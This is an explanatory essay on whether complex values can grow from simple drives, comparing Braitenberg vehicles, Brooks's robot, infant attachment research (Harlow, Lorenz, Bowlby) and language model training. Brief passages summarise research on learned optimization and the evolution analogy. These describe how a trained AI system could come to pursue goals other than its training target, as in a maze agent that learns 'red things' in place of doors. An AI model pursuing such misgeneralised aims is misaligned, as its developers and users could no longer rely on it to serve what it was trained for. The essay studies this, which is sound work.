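# Can complex values grow out of simple drives? Evolved instincts and trained machines compared

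## Drives, rewards and values: what is being compared

People and many other animals begin life with a small set of reactions and develop loyalties, tastes and grudges that no gene specifies. Psychologists have long asked how this happens. The question has recently become practical in artificial intelligence (AI) because engineers training a machine also start with something simple, a signal that marks some of its outputs as better than others, and need to know what the finished machine will pursue.

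A newborn cries when nobody is near, sucks whatever touches its lips and clings to whatever it can grip. A year later it loves one particular person. It searches for her when she leaves the room, and it won't accept a kind stranger with a bottle in her place. How much of this is innate?

A baby's genes presumably don't specify its caregiver's face, because they were in place before anyone knew who the caregiver would be. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes the general point in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* that some useful patterns, such as the smell of one individual tree, are too specific for an inborn detector to have evolved. But he thinks, based on evidence from newborns, that the human brainstem forces attention onto faces and speech. So the inborn part could be as simple as "look at faces", and the baby could learn from experience which face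 matters.

An innate drive here means a response or reward signal present before learning, such as crying when alone or pleasure in sweetness. Reward is a signal, in a brain or a program, that strengthens the computation or behaviour that preceded it; it need not involve any feeling. A value is a lasting, learned tendency to pursue or protect something, and it shapes choices across many situations. Wanting to get out of debt (Byrnes's example) is a learned goal, not a drive, because inborn circuits do not represent the concept of debt.

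Two values, or apparent values, recur below. Attachment is a lasting preference for one particular individual, with search or distress on separation. Betrayal is harming, for one's own gain, someone who relies on one's cooperation. These definitions deliberately leave out feelings and intentions so that we can ask whether a robot betrays without first deciding whether it has a mind, but this makes the answers depend heavily on how we interpret behaviour.

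### Apparent motives and represented goals

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. Both take about as straight a line when nothing is in the way. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, which press uselessly against it, but Romeo will climb over a wall to reach Juliet. He has a fixed end and changes his path as often as he must, while the filings have a fixed path that may or may not reach the magnet.

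An apparent motive is one that an observer ascribes to something because its behaviour fits, whatever is going on inside it, as when someone says that iron filings "want" a magnet. A represented goal, such as Romeo's goal of reaching Juliet, is an outcome that a system represents internally and steers towards by different routes.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw much the same distinction for machines in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not trying to, because its designer searched for a suitable shape and the cap itself searches for nothing. One can always write down an objective that an object's behaviour appears to serve, but for a bottle cap this is little more than "behave like a bottle cap". Whether a system contains an objective of its own, and uses it to choose among possible actions,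 depends on its internal workings.

Behaviour can still count as evidence of a motive if the candidate motives would lead to different actions in the situation observed. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" fit the training record equally well. To distinguish them, we would need to test the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. The test would show how the agent generalises, meaning how what it learned in training carries over to situations it did not meet there.

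One experiment shows how awkward it can be to infer goals from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that departed from the best route went towards the key. An onlooker might well say that the model wanted the key. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that try to read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found.

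That is better evidence than behaviour alone, though it falls short of proof. A system can have a map that includes the goal square without preferring to reach it, and in this case the goal came from the instructions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the deeper objection that neither method can distinguish direction towards one goal from direction towards a more finely specified one. A baby, for example, might be seeking its mother, her face, or the relief that follows seeing it. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well some formal model fits the system. One can grant much of this and still keep James's distinction, because the filings never go round the card.

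### How reward builds value

The simplest account of learning from reward fits on one line:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

In the formula, "value" means only the amount of reward a cue predicts, which is narrower than the definition above. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the prediction. Psychologists call the formula the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, use it to explain the kind of conditioning Pavlov found in dogs that learned to salivate at a bell.

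Suppose a caregiver's face appears and food follows. The food counts as a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the face starts with a value of 0.

- First meal: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- Second meal: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75
- Third meal: 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875

Each meal closes half of the remaining gap between the face's value and 1, so after *n* meals the value is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The increases shrink because the baby expects the food more each time. If the face appears without food after three meals, the error is negative and the value drops from 0.875 to about 0.44. With a lower learning rate, the baby would learn the face's value more slowly and also unlearn it more slowly.

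Brains seem to compute something close to this error. Dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that send signals to much of the rest of the brain, fire in a burst when a monkey finds food it did not expect. Daw and Tobler describe an experiment in which five pictures predicted a drink with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The less the monkey expected the drink, the stronger the burst when it came. When an expected drink did not come, firing dipped below its usual level. Daw and Tobler say researchers now tie dopamine more to reinforcement, the tendency to repeat what earned a reward, than to the feeling of pleasure.

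Many things come before a meal. A baby about to be fed hears a voice, smells milk and perhaps notices a lamp and a bib. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier events should get credit for a reward. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the cues compete for that credit. The learner adds up the predictions from all the cues present, then uses the difference between the actual reward and that sum to adjust the prediction from each cue.

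Suppose the mother's face has reached 0.875 for the baby, and the mother now wears a bright bib for the first time. Together the two cues predict 0.875 + 0 and the food brings 1, so the error is only 0.125. Each cue gains half of that, which puts the bib at 0.0625. It stays there because the two cues now add up to 1 and no error remains. If the face and bib had both been new, each would have gone straight to 0.5. The bib's smaller gain is an example of blocking, which Kamin found in animals in 1969, though Daw and Tobler note that the rule is not the only possible explanation. The lamp is a weak predictor for another reason. It is often on when no food comes, and each time that happens it loses some of what it gained.

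The rule also has a known failure. If footsteps regularly come before the face on occasions when no food follows, the footsteps should acquire a negative value under the formula, because the face predicted food and none came. But real animals can learn to respond to such a cue as though it predicted food itself, which is called second-order conditioning. Temporal-difference learning, an extension of the rule to sequences of events, handles this by treating a new prediction of reward as partly rewarding. Recordings of dopamine fit this account. LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* explains that the dopamine burst disappears at a fully expected reward and appears at the cue that predicts it. Value can therefore spread to things that no drive marked out, which is important to whether complex values can grow out of simple drives.

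A learner can credit a reward to thoughts as well as to sights and sounds. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* quotes a message in which the AI researcher Alex Turner supposes that reward reinforces whichever thoughts credit assignment identifies as having led to it. If so, a learner cannot come to value something it never thinks about.

The number 0.875 is a forecast of food, not a measure of love. Researchers have long disputed whether attachment is a by-product of feeding, and the evidence from infants and monkeys bears directly on that question. The example shows only that a general rule and one crude reward can single out an individual whom nobody specified.

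### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that produces text, and its makers usually build it in stages. It starts as a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, set more or less at random. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in very large amounts of mostly human text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts all the numbers slightly so that the words that actually came next become a little more probable. The makers don't program in a concept of loyalty, but the network has to predict the next line of many stories about loyal and disloyal people.

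Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the sort of answer the makers want. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second network trained to predict raters' preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

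The last stage of training most closely resembles the example of the baby and the face. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several standard algorithms for machine reinforcement learning estimate values and correct them with a reward prediction error, much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. Language models often learn by somewhat different algorithms, which adjust the probability of whole answers. Credit assignment is just as hard for these algorithms, because one score may have to cover a thousand words, with no sure way to tell which of them were responsible for it. Pretraining has no reward in this sense, only an error in predicting text.

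### Two versions of the analogy

People who compare evolved creatures with trained machines do not all match up the same parts.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out what may be called the selection version of the comparison, in which natural selection corresponds to AI training. Selection favours organisms by their inclusive fitness, a measure of how far an organism's traits spread its genes, including through effects on relatives. It produced human brains, which pursue aims other than inclusive fitness. Some people, for example, decide against having children. By analogy, engineers could train a system hard on one objective and get a system that pursues another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, relies on this version when he argues that training on an exact target does not put that target inside the machine. Hubinger and colleagues were more guarded. They offered the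 comparison as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen, and said they did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

In the lifetime version, Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* matches the human genome with the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime with training, and the adult with the trained agent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The reward circuits that the genome lays down then correspond to the reward that the engineers choose, and natural selection corresponds to the engineers.

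| In AI | Selection version | Lifetime version |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers | No clear counterpart | Natural selection |
| The reward or training objective | Inclusive fitness | The genome's reward circuits |
| Training | Selection over many generations | Learning within one life |
| The trained model | The human brain and its aims | An adult's values and habits |

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues for comparing machine training with learning within a human lifetime. Selection acts on genes, which build a learner that then forms values, whereas gradient descent changes the machine's own processing directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning, nearly all of which are lost when they die, while selection shifts the balance of inherited traits only slightly. Human learning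 also provides more evidence, because billions of people have grown up but the human species evolved only once. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* put about 60% of the evidential weight on human learning and about 4% on evolution, although a later note moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

These are fair reasons to prefer the lifetime version where a machine learns mainly from reward, but that version fits language models less well. An essay in Asterisk that is sympathetic to Byrnes concedes that engineers do not train these models in the brain-like way he describes, and that a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends, while a person goes on learning. Language models also learn from a vast amount of text before they receive any reward, which babies do not.

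The selection version also leads us to expect that a trained system's aims will be only loosely related to the target, while the lifetime version leads us to expect aims that resemble whatever earned reward during training. Similarly, a person who grew up fond of dogs tends to keep wanting dogs to exist. We can test both versions against the examples of contraception and artificial sweeteners.

Evolution and machine training both use proxies, which are things rewarded or selected because they usually accompany the result that matters. The Asterisk essay points out that survival and reproduction come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied rewards for food, warmth, play and company instead. Engineers similarly reward answers that raters like, hoping those answers are also true and useful.

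Whichever version one favours, four questions can be put to a wheeled toy, a baby or a language model alike:

1. What was specified?
2. What process built on it?
3. What came out?
4. Where did the complexity come from?

For the baby at its meals, the specification was a reward for food and perhaps an attraction to faces. The process was error-driven learning, and the result was a high value for one face. The fourth question is the hardest. Part of the answer lies in the surroundings, because the same woman kept coming back, and a baby with identical drives but a different carer each day would have learned something else. For a language model, the surroundings include an enormous body of human writing, so a motive that seems to have grown from a simple objective may already have been in the data. In some cases, as with James's filings, most of the complexity is in the observer's description.

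## Braitenberg's vehicles: fear and love from two wires

In 1984 Valentino Braitenberg, an Italian neuroscientist, published *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology*, a short book about imaginary machines on wheels. The first few consist of sensors, motors and wires. They have no memory and run no program, yet Braitenberg called them cowardly, aggressive and loving. He also reminded readers that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves" (quoted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4*, 2007). The vehicles are a convenient first case because we know exactly what their builder specified.

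The vehicle is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel forwards. The closer a sensor is to a light, the stronger its signal. One wire runs from each sensor to a motor. The builder chooses only whether the wires stay on their own side or cross over, and whether their signals speed the wheels up (excitatory wires) or slow them down (inhibitory wires). The cart veers left when the right wheel turns faster, and right when the left wheel does.

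Suppose a lamp ahead and to the left makes the left sensor give 0.8 and the right sensor 0.4. In this example, an excitatory wire sets its wheel's speed to the signal, and an inhibitory wire sets it to 1 − signal. The 1 is needed because an inhibitory wire must have some speed to reduce. The University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains that the motors therefore need some drive of their own in the dark.

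| Vehicle and wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Speed | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: uncrossed, excitatory | 0.8 | 0.4 | Right, away from the lamp | Fast near the lamp, slower as it gets away | Fear |
| 2b: crossed, excitatory | 0.4 | 0.8 | Left, towards the lamp | Speeds up until it hits | Aggression |
| 3a: uncrossed, inhibitory | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | Left, towards the lamp | Slows down and stops, facing the lamp | Love |
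| 3b: crossed, inhibitory | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | Right, away from the lamp | Slow near the lamp, faster as it leaves | Explorer |

In both the aggressive and the loving cart, the right wheel is 0.4 faster than the left, so at this moment they turn equally sharply towards the lamp. But their average wheel speeds differ. If the two sensors read L and R, the average is (L + R)/2 with excitatory wires and 1 − (L + R)/2 with inhibitory ones, which here gives 0.6 and 0.4. When both carts face the lamp and their sensors read 0.9, the aggressive cart moves at 0.9, while the loving one moves at 0.1 and will stop if the readings reach 1.

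The names fit less well in some positions than in others. According to notes from the University of Sussex, the fearful cart may drive straight into a lamp directly ahead of it, because both sensors read the same and both wheels turn at the same speed. An animal that feared the lamp presumably would not do this. The explorer can come to rest facing away from a light, but Ferworn (2017), in *New Perspectives on Intelligence*, notes that any slight disturbance will set it drifting again.

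Braitenberg gave a cart called Vehicle 3c four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. Its heat sensors have the fearful wiring and its light sensors have the aggressive wiring, so it turns away from hot places and smashes light bulbs. Inhibitory wires from the oxygen and organic matter sensors keep it where both are plentiful, and it moves on when they run low. Braitenberg said one had to admit that this cart had a system of values. In this report's terms, these values are innate drives, because the cart did not learn them and experience will not change them.

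In Vehicle 4, another small change makes the behaviour look like ambivalence: the wheel speeds up with the signal only to a point, then slows down. Suppose the wires cross and each wheel's speed equals its signal up to 0.5 and 1 − signal beyond that. When the cart is far from a lamp on its left, its left sensor might read 0.4 and its right sensor 0.2. The right wheel then runs at 0.4 and the left at 0.2, so the cart turns towards the lamp. Close up, with readings of 0.9 and 0.7, the right wheel runs at 0.1 and the left at 0.3, so the cart turns away. Such a cart can repeatedly approach, veer off and circle back. If the builder also adds thresholds, so that a wheel stays still until the signal is strong enough, the cart seems to hesitate and then decide. According to lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College, we might be tempted to credit it with free will.

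### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg's general lesson from this was that inventing a machine is easier than analysing one, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. In Zurich, the Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality* project built two-sensor carts with plug-in cables and gave them to school pupils aged 12 to 16, with one cart and one torch for each group of three. After a ten-minute introduction, the pupils were trying out wirings and finding different behaviours for themselves.

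An observer who sees only the behaviour has the harder job of inferring the wiring. Braitenberg thought that watching from outside could never reveal the wiring for certain, even in theory, because many different mechanisms behave identically. Two inhibitory wires can make a cart roll up to a lamp and stop, but so can a computer with a camera, a map of the room and a route planner, and on an empty floor the two carts might move in just the same way. He added that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it.

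That last claim is about human psychology, so it can be tested on people. Swarthmore College assigned its students to test it with three simulated robots, all running the same program, which makes them turn towards light and back away when stuck. Two of the robots carry light bulbs on their backs, so the robots are drawn to one another as well as to a lamp in the corner. Each student had to have three people watch the robots for at least five minutes, and note whether they spoke of "likes" and "wants" and whether they guessed that the controls were more complex than they were.

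The law doesn't imply that someone who can build a cart can predict what it will do. According to the Sussex notes, with wires like those of Vehicle 4 you have to run the cart to find out. Brown University's *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* similarly says that engineers may have a robot's whole program in front of them and still struggle to explain how it produces the robot's behavior. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) reports that the philosopher Jeff Yoshimi and the research scientist Scott Hotton spent ten years on a book that, by its account, confirms and extends Braitenberg's ideas.

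Inventing a mechanism that works doesn't show that nature uses the same one. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, quotes Mirolli and Parisi, who say that building a system that reproduces a phenomenon gives you a candidate explanation of it, but by no means a certain one. Cosma Shalizi is more hopeful. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi suggests that if designing a mechanism is so much easier than working out nature's, perhaps nature's isn't insuperably complicated either. The difficulty may lie in the analysis rather than in the brain. This seems right as a caution against assuming complexity, but it doesn't show how simple an infant's love for its mother is.

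### What further layers add

The early carts react only to what their sensors register at that moment. Braitenberg's book describes fourteen types, and the later ones are also shaped by past experience. He imagined a wire called mnemotrix, which conducts better the more often the two parts it connects are active together. If a cart repeatedly encounters heat near bright lamps, the wire between its light detector and its heat detector strengthens, until light alone triggers the heat response and the cart turns away before it gets hot.

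Learning with Mnemotrix is cruder than with the error-driven rule. Mnemotrix responds only to two things occurring together, so it would link the mother's new bib to food even though her face already predicts the meal.

A second imaginary wire, ergotrix, conducts in only one direction and strengthens between parts that are active in quick succession, so a cart can learn that thunder follows lightning and not merely that the two go together. Shalizi can't think of a real material that behaves this way, though he says a few circuit elements could simulate it. Braitenberg then adds circuits that predict what comes next and survival rules that can overrule the predictions. He takes these rules from carts that have been through a rough natural selection, in which people copy the carts carelessly and any cart that wrecks itself or leaves the lab is eliminated. The resulting design resembles an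 animal with a learned model of the world on top of innate drives, although Braitenberg offered it only as a thought experiment.

Real machines had combined several simple responses long before Braitenberg's vehicles. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* presents the "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in the 1940s as an example of how natural a simple circuit's behavior can look. A light sensor steered the tortoise towards a lamp, a switch in the shell made it back away from obstacles, and when its batteries ran low it went to a charging hutch marked by a light.

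In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned layering into a method he called a subsumption architecture. Engineers build and debug a complete control system for the simplest behaviour and never alter it afterwards. They then add another layer, which can read the first layer's data and replace some of that layer's signals with its own for a set time. The lower layer keeps running throughout, so the robot falls back on the simpler behaviour when the higher layer has nothing useful to send.

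Brooks's robot was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall, with a ring of twelve sonars, and it spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It had three layers:

- **Avoid.** The robot treats every object its sonars detect as a force pushing it away, weaker with the square of the distance. It adds the forces up and moves off when the total is large, and it halts if something is directly in front. With this layer alone it found a big empty space and sat there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways.
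- **Wander.** About every ten seconds this layer picks a new heading. A module combines the heading with the pushes from nearby objects and sends the result to the motors in place of the plain "run away" command.
- **Explore.** When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer stops the wandering and looks for a clear corridor. It stores a direction and a distance, then sends headings towards that spot while keeping track of how far the robot has actually moved. Brooks had planned to use cameras here, but the vision software was unfinished and sonar stood in for it.

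The explore layer overrides the random headings with its own, but these still pass through the module that steers around obstacles. When people walked in front of the robot, it detoured and still reached the place it had picked, even when it had to pass between closely spaced objects.

Unlike Braitenberg's explorer, Brooks's robot stores a destination and corrects its course towards it, so to a limited extent it represents a goal. If a sonar error put the destination behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled and the robot sat still. The explore layer then detected that the robot was idle and changed the goal by picking another corridor, whereas Romeo would have looked for a way round the wall.

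Brooks's first design principle is that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that an observer may be ascribing the complexity to the creature. If a creature winds between desks and passers-by, for example, many of the bends in its track are there because of those obstacles.

### Is the love only in the description?

A sceptic will say that Cart 3a only appears to have a motive. It contains two wires and a subtraction, and Braitenberg added the word "love". By the same standard, one could say that a furnace wants the house warm, which the Brown notes call "a little presumptuous". They suggest saying instead that the furnace acts to bring an error signal to zero, though they concede that the language of goals and desires is often very useful.

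One reply is that some animals steer similarly. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* (Shaikh and Rañó, 2020) reviews work that uses the vehicles to study the neural mechanisms behind animal behaviour. Researchers have applied such models to fruit flies and cockroaches following smells, and to lizards and bats locating sounds. The wiring is therefore useful for studying real animals, but that doesn't justify the word "love". If a fly reaches its food by comparing two signals, we could just as well conclude that the fly has no more motive than the cart.

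The better reply, to my mind the only one with much force, is that motives may come in degrees.

Shalizi describes Braitenberg's method as adding complications until we can't resist describing the machine in mental terms. No single step in that sequence marks the point where a motive appears, but each addition changes what the machine can do. A cart with memory can avoid a lamp that burned it before, and a robot with a stored destination can walk around a bystander and carry on. We can ask whether a machine does these things without first agreeing on when it has a motive.

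Cart 3a shows very few of them. If it settles in front of one lamp and someone swaps that lamp for another of the same brightness, its readings don't change and it stays where it is, because nothing in it records which lamp it was facing. If someone switches the lamp off in a dark room, both signals fall to 0, so both wheels run at 1 − 0 = 1 and the cart drives off at full speed. A baby would search for its missing mother or cry, but the cart has no lasting tie to one particular light.

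The cart can't reach its goal by a new route either. If a board between the cart and the lamp blocks all the light, the cart has nothing to steer by. The Sussex notes call getting stuck in corners the Achilles heel of these vehicles. The Brown notes suggest adding a little randomness, or a routine that breaks off any action that has gone on too long. They observe that in an animal we might take the sudden stop for boredom or frustration. Either change could free the cart from the corner, but it would then head for whatever light it sensed next.

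A cart would need a sensor that could tell two similar lamps apart, a memory of the difference, and wiring that made the difference affect its movement in order to favour one lamp over the other.

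## Attachment in infants, monkeys and voles

Unlike Braitenberg's loving cart, a baby can become attached to one person. In *The Nature of the Child's Tie to his Mother* (1958), the British psychiatrist and psychoanalyst John Bowlby proposed a theory of how this happens.

The usual answer at the time was food. Psychologists called hunger a primary drive, meaning an unlearned bodily need. In this account, the mother appears, milk follows and the baby's hunger fades. After many meals, her presence becomes rewarding in itself, and the baby has acquired a "secondary drive" for her company. Psychoanalysts and learning theorists both held versions of this view. The example of the face that reached a value of 0.875 after three meals is a simple version of secondary-drive theory.

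Bowlby came to doubt it while studying children separated from their parents by war or hospital rules. Petters (2019), in *The Attachment Control System and Computational Modeling*, recounts that Bowlby could find nothing in psychoanalysis to explain how these children reacted to separation and reunion, or how the tie to the mother developed.

His own theory starts from five responses that a baby doesn't have to learn: sucking, clinging, following, crying and smiling. Sucking, clinging and following keep the baby close to its mother, although at first it can follow her only with its eyes. Crying and smiling get her to come or stay. All five are innate drives as defined earlier, and only sucking has much to do with food.

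The responses mature at different times during the first year, and at first they work with almost anyone. A newborn may stop crying in anyone's arms, and a two-month-old smiles at most faces. But in an ordinary household one person answers most of the cries and returns most of the smiles, so the baby comes to direct each response mainly at her. Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and Loss*, describes this sort of narrowing as a restriction in the range of stimuli that will set off a response. Eventually the five responses work together, and they predictably bring the child close to its mother and keep it there.

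Bowlby's theory requires more to be innately specified than secondary-drive theory, which requires only a reward for food. In both theories, the baby learns from experience who its mother is. The theories are hard to tell apart in most homes because the person who feeds the baby also holds it, talks to it and comes when it cries. The same problem arises in the maze where every door is red. To find out which theory was right, researchers had to separate feeding from the rest of the mother's care.

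### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

Harry Harlow, an American psychologist, studied attachment in rhesus monkeys. His laboratory bottle-fed infants apart from their mothers and laid folded gauze diapers on the cage floors. The infants became so attached to these pads that they showed distress when staff removed the pads for a short time each day. The pads gave no milk, so Harlow had reason to doubt that food fully explained the attachment.

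Harlow built two kinds of artificial mother, one of bare wire mesh and a similar one with a soft cloth cover. Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment* describes the main experiment, in which eight newborn monkeys each had one mother of each kind. Four got milk only from the wire mother, and the other four only from the cloth mother. If food creates attachment, the wire-fed infants should have come to prefer the wire mother, and each meal should have strengthened that preference.

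Whether they were fed by the cloth mother or the wire mother, infant monkeys often spent 17 or 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and little more than one hour on the wire one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*, the wire-fed infants went to the wire mother to drink and then returned at once to the cloth one. Over the 165 days that Harlow's group kept records, the wire-fed infants became no more responsive to the wire mother.

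Harlow raised one group of infants with only a wire mother and another with only a cloth mother to test whether the wire mother fed infants poorly. The Marginalian (2016) quotes his finding that both groups drank the same amount of milk and gained the same amount of weight, although the infants with wire mothers had softer stools, which he thought might have a psychological cause.

Harlow also frightened the infants, for example with a toy that beat a drum. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) reports that they overwhelmingly sought comfort from the cloth mother, whichever figure had fed them, and that this preference grew with time and experience. In an unfamiliar room with the cloth mother present, an infant would explore, run back when something startled it, then venture out again. According to the Association for Psychological Science, infants without the cloth mother froze with fear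 or huddled in a ball sucking their thumbs.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that food is the reward that builds attachment, but they leave open how infants learn attachment, and reward learning could still explain it. If soft contact is itself rewarding, the error-driven rule described earlier will give a high value to whatever supplies it, and an infant that clings to a cloth figure for 17 hours a day gets a lot of practice. Harlow suspected that nursing matters to affection mainly because it guarantees frequent, close contact with the mother.

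The experiment also had weaknesses. It used only eight monkeys, and photographs show that the two surrogates had different heads as well as different bodies. A rhesus infant also spends much of its early life gripping its mother's fur, while a human baby has no fur to grip and can't hold on for long. Contact may therefore matter less to a child than to a young monkey, and Bowlby's other responses, such as smiling, may matter more.

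The cloth mother is also a good example of a proxy. In the wild, a warm, soft thing that an infant monkey can cling to is nearly always its mother, so a drive to cling to soft things brings the infant protection and milk. Harlow provided only the softness, and the infants still clung to the cloth mother.

Harlow found that monkeys first given the surrogates at about eight months old also came to prefer the cloth one, but they spent less time on it and took less reassurance from it than monkeys that had known it from birth. A drive and a suitable object apparently don't produce as strong an attachment if they come together too late.

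### Imprinting

Harlow's infants chose between only two candidates, whereas a gosling on a busy lake may have to pick out the right bird to follow from hundreds. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how it does this, and his work helped turn Bowlby towards ethology, the study of animal behaviour, in the early 1950s.

A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it meets. It soon learns what that thing looks like, and from then on follows it and shies away from others. This process is called imprinting. Goslings that hatched in Lorenz's care followed Lorenz. Goose parents don't bring food to their young, which struck Bowlby because a bond that forms without feeding can't be a secondary drive built on hunger.

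Unlike the loving cart, the gosling can remember one particular object. It chooses that object by a very simple rule, attaching to whatever moved in front of it during its first hours. It doesn't need to keep track of rewards or improve a prediction with each meal.

The drawback of imprinting is that a gosling has little chance to correct an early mistake. A learner using the error-driven rule would gradually lower the value it gave to a zoologist who didn't provide what a mother goose does, but an imprinted gosling keeps following him. Imprinting works in nature because the first large moving thing near a nest is almost always the mother. Much of the apparent cleverness therefore comes from the gosling's surroundings, as with Brooks's robot winding its way between desks.

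Children form attachments more slowly and flexibly. Bowlby and his colleague James Robertson found the typical reactions to separation in children over six months old, so a baby has been picked up, talked to and fed for half a year before its tie to one person shows so plainly. That leaves time for experience to correct a poor first guess, which is one reason to think children do more than imprint.

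### A set distance from the caregiver

The five responses explain how a baby gets close to its mother, but a toddler doesn't always try to get as close as possible. It will play happily some way off, glance round, and suddenly run back. By 1969 Bowlby had a different kind of model for this, taken from control engineering.

Bowlby wanted to explain behaviour that looks purposeful without first assuming the purpose. Saying that a child seeks its mother because it "wants" or "needs" her takes out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls an intelligence loan, because it assumes a clever agent without explaining how that agent works. Bowlby had heard this kind of complaint in person. Petters reproduces an exchange from a 1954 meeting at which Grey Walter, who built the light-seeking robot tortoises, asked Bowlby whether he could measure the superego, Freud's name for the conscience. When Bowlby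 admitted that he could not, Walter asked what the point of discussing it was.

A control system, such as a thermostat, compares the present state of something with a set state and acts to reduce the difference. In Bowlby's model the thing under control is the child's distance from its caregiver:

error = actual distance − set distance

Suppose a toddler in a park has a set distance of 10 metres from the caregiver (the number is invented). If the toddler is farther away than that, the error is positive and the child acts to close the gap. Otherwise, the child is free to do something else.

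- The mother sits 6 metres away. The error is 6 − 10 = −4, and the child plays.
- She walks on until she is 14 metres away. The error is 14 − 10 = 4, and the child follows or calls until she is within 10 metres again.
- A large dog barks. The set distance falls to 0, so even at 10 metres the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the child runs to her and clings.

The bark changes how much distance from its mother the child will tolerate, without changing the distance itself. Tiredness, illness, cold, pain or a rebuff from another adult can have the same effect. Simply Psychology's *John Bowlby’s Attachment Theory* describes crying, clinging and following as instinctive behaviours that serve to keep the caregiver near. In the control model, a mother who gets up to leave will also set them off.

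The more strongly something rouses attachment behaviour, the closer the infant must get to its mother before the behaviour stops. After a mild worry, seeing her or hearing her voice may be enough, but after a bad fright the infant needs to be in her arms. Harlow's monkeys fit this pattern well. When startled, they ran to the cloth mother, clung for a while, and then went back to exploring.

The model also shows how a represented goal might grow out of responses that have none. A newborn can cry when alone without having any idea of its mother. She comes because she hears the crying, and the crying stops because she came, so the baby's motive of calling her is only apparent. A toddler who is trying to reach its mother and finds the kitchen door closed may go round by the hall, or shout for her instead. Because it uses different means to reach the same end, the toddler, like Romeo, is pursuing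 a goal by James's test.

Children learn where their caregiver is likely to be and how she will respond, and Bowlby called this set of expectations an internal working model. Two toddlers with the same innate responses can therefore behave differently when their mothers leave the room. A toddler who has learned that its mother usually returns soon may protest briefly and go back to its bricks. One who has learned that its mother may be gone for hours may cling to her before she reaches the door.

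This makes attachment harder to measure. According to Petters, one of the ideas Bowlby wanted to keep from psychoanalysis was that you can't tell how attached a child is from how much it clings or how long it protests after a separation. The child who goes back to its bricks may love its mother as much as one who keeps protesting. Search and distress are good evidence that an attachment exists, but a poor measure of its strength.

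Bowlby kept another psychoanalytic idea, that early attachments are prototypes for later love. An internal working model could explain how, since a child who has learned to expect rejection might also expect it from new people. If so, the model is a value in the full sense used here. But it's also the part of the theory furthest from simple drives and hardest to test.

### Objections to Bowlby

According to Petters, Bowlby already held in 1958 that attachment develops through a baby's interactions with its caregivers, and that only the component responses are innate. Some readers thought that a theory with instincts in it must treat attachment as developing by itself from a fixed plan, but Petters replies that Bowlby never held this view.

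A more difficult objection is that the control system is just a metaphor. Bowlby's examples of such systems were simple, and psychologists could accept them without changing how they worked. Petters thinks modern computing answers this objection because researchers can now build the system and see whether it behaves like a child, as the designers of artificial infants have tried to do. That is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, but it doesn't show that children work this way.

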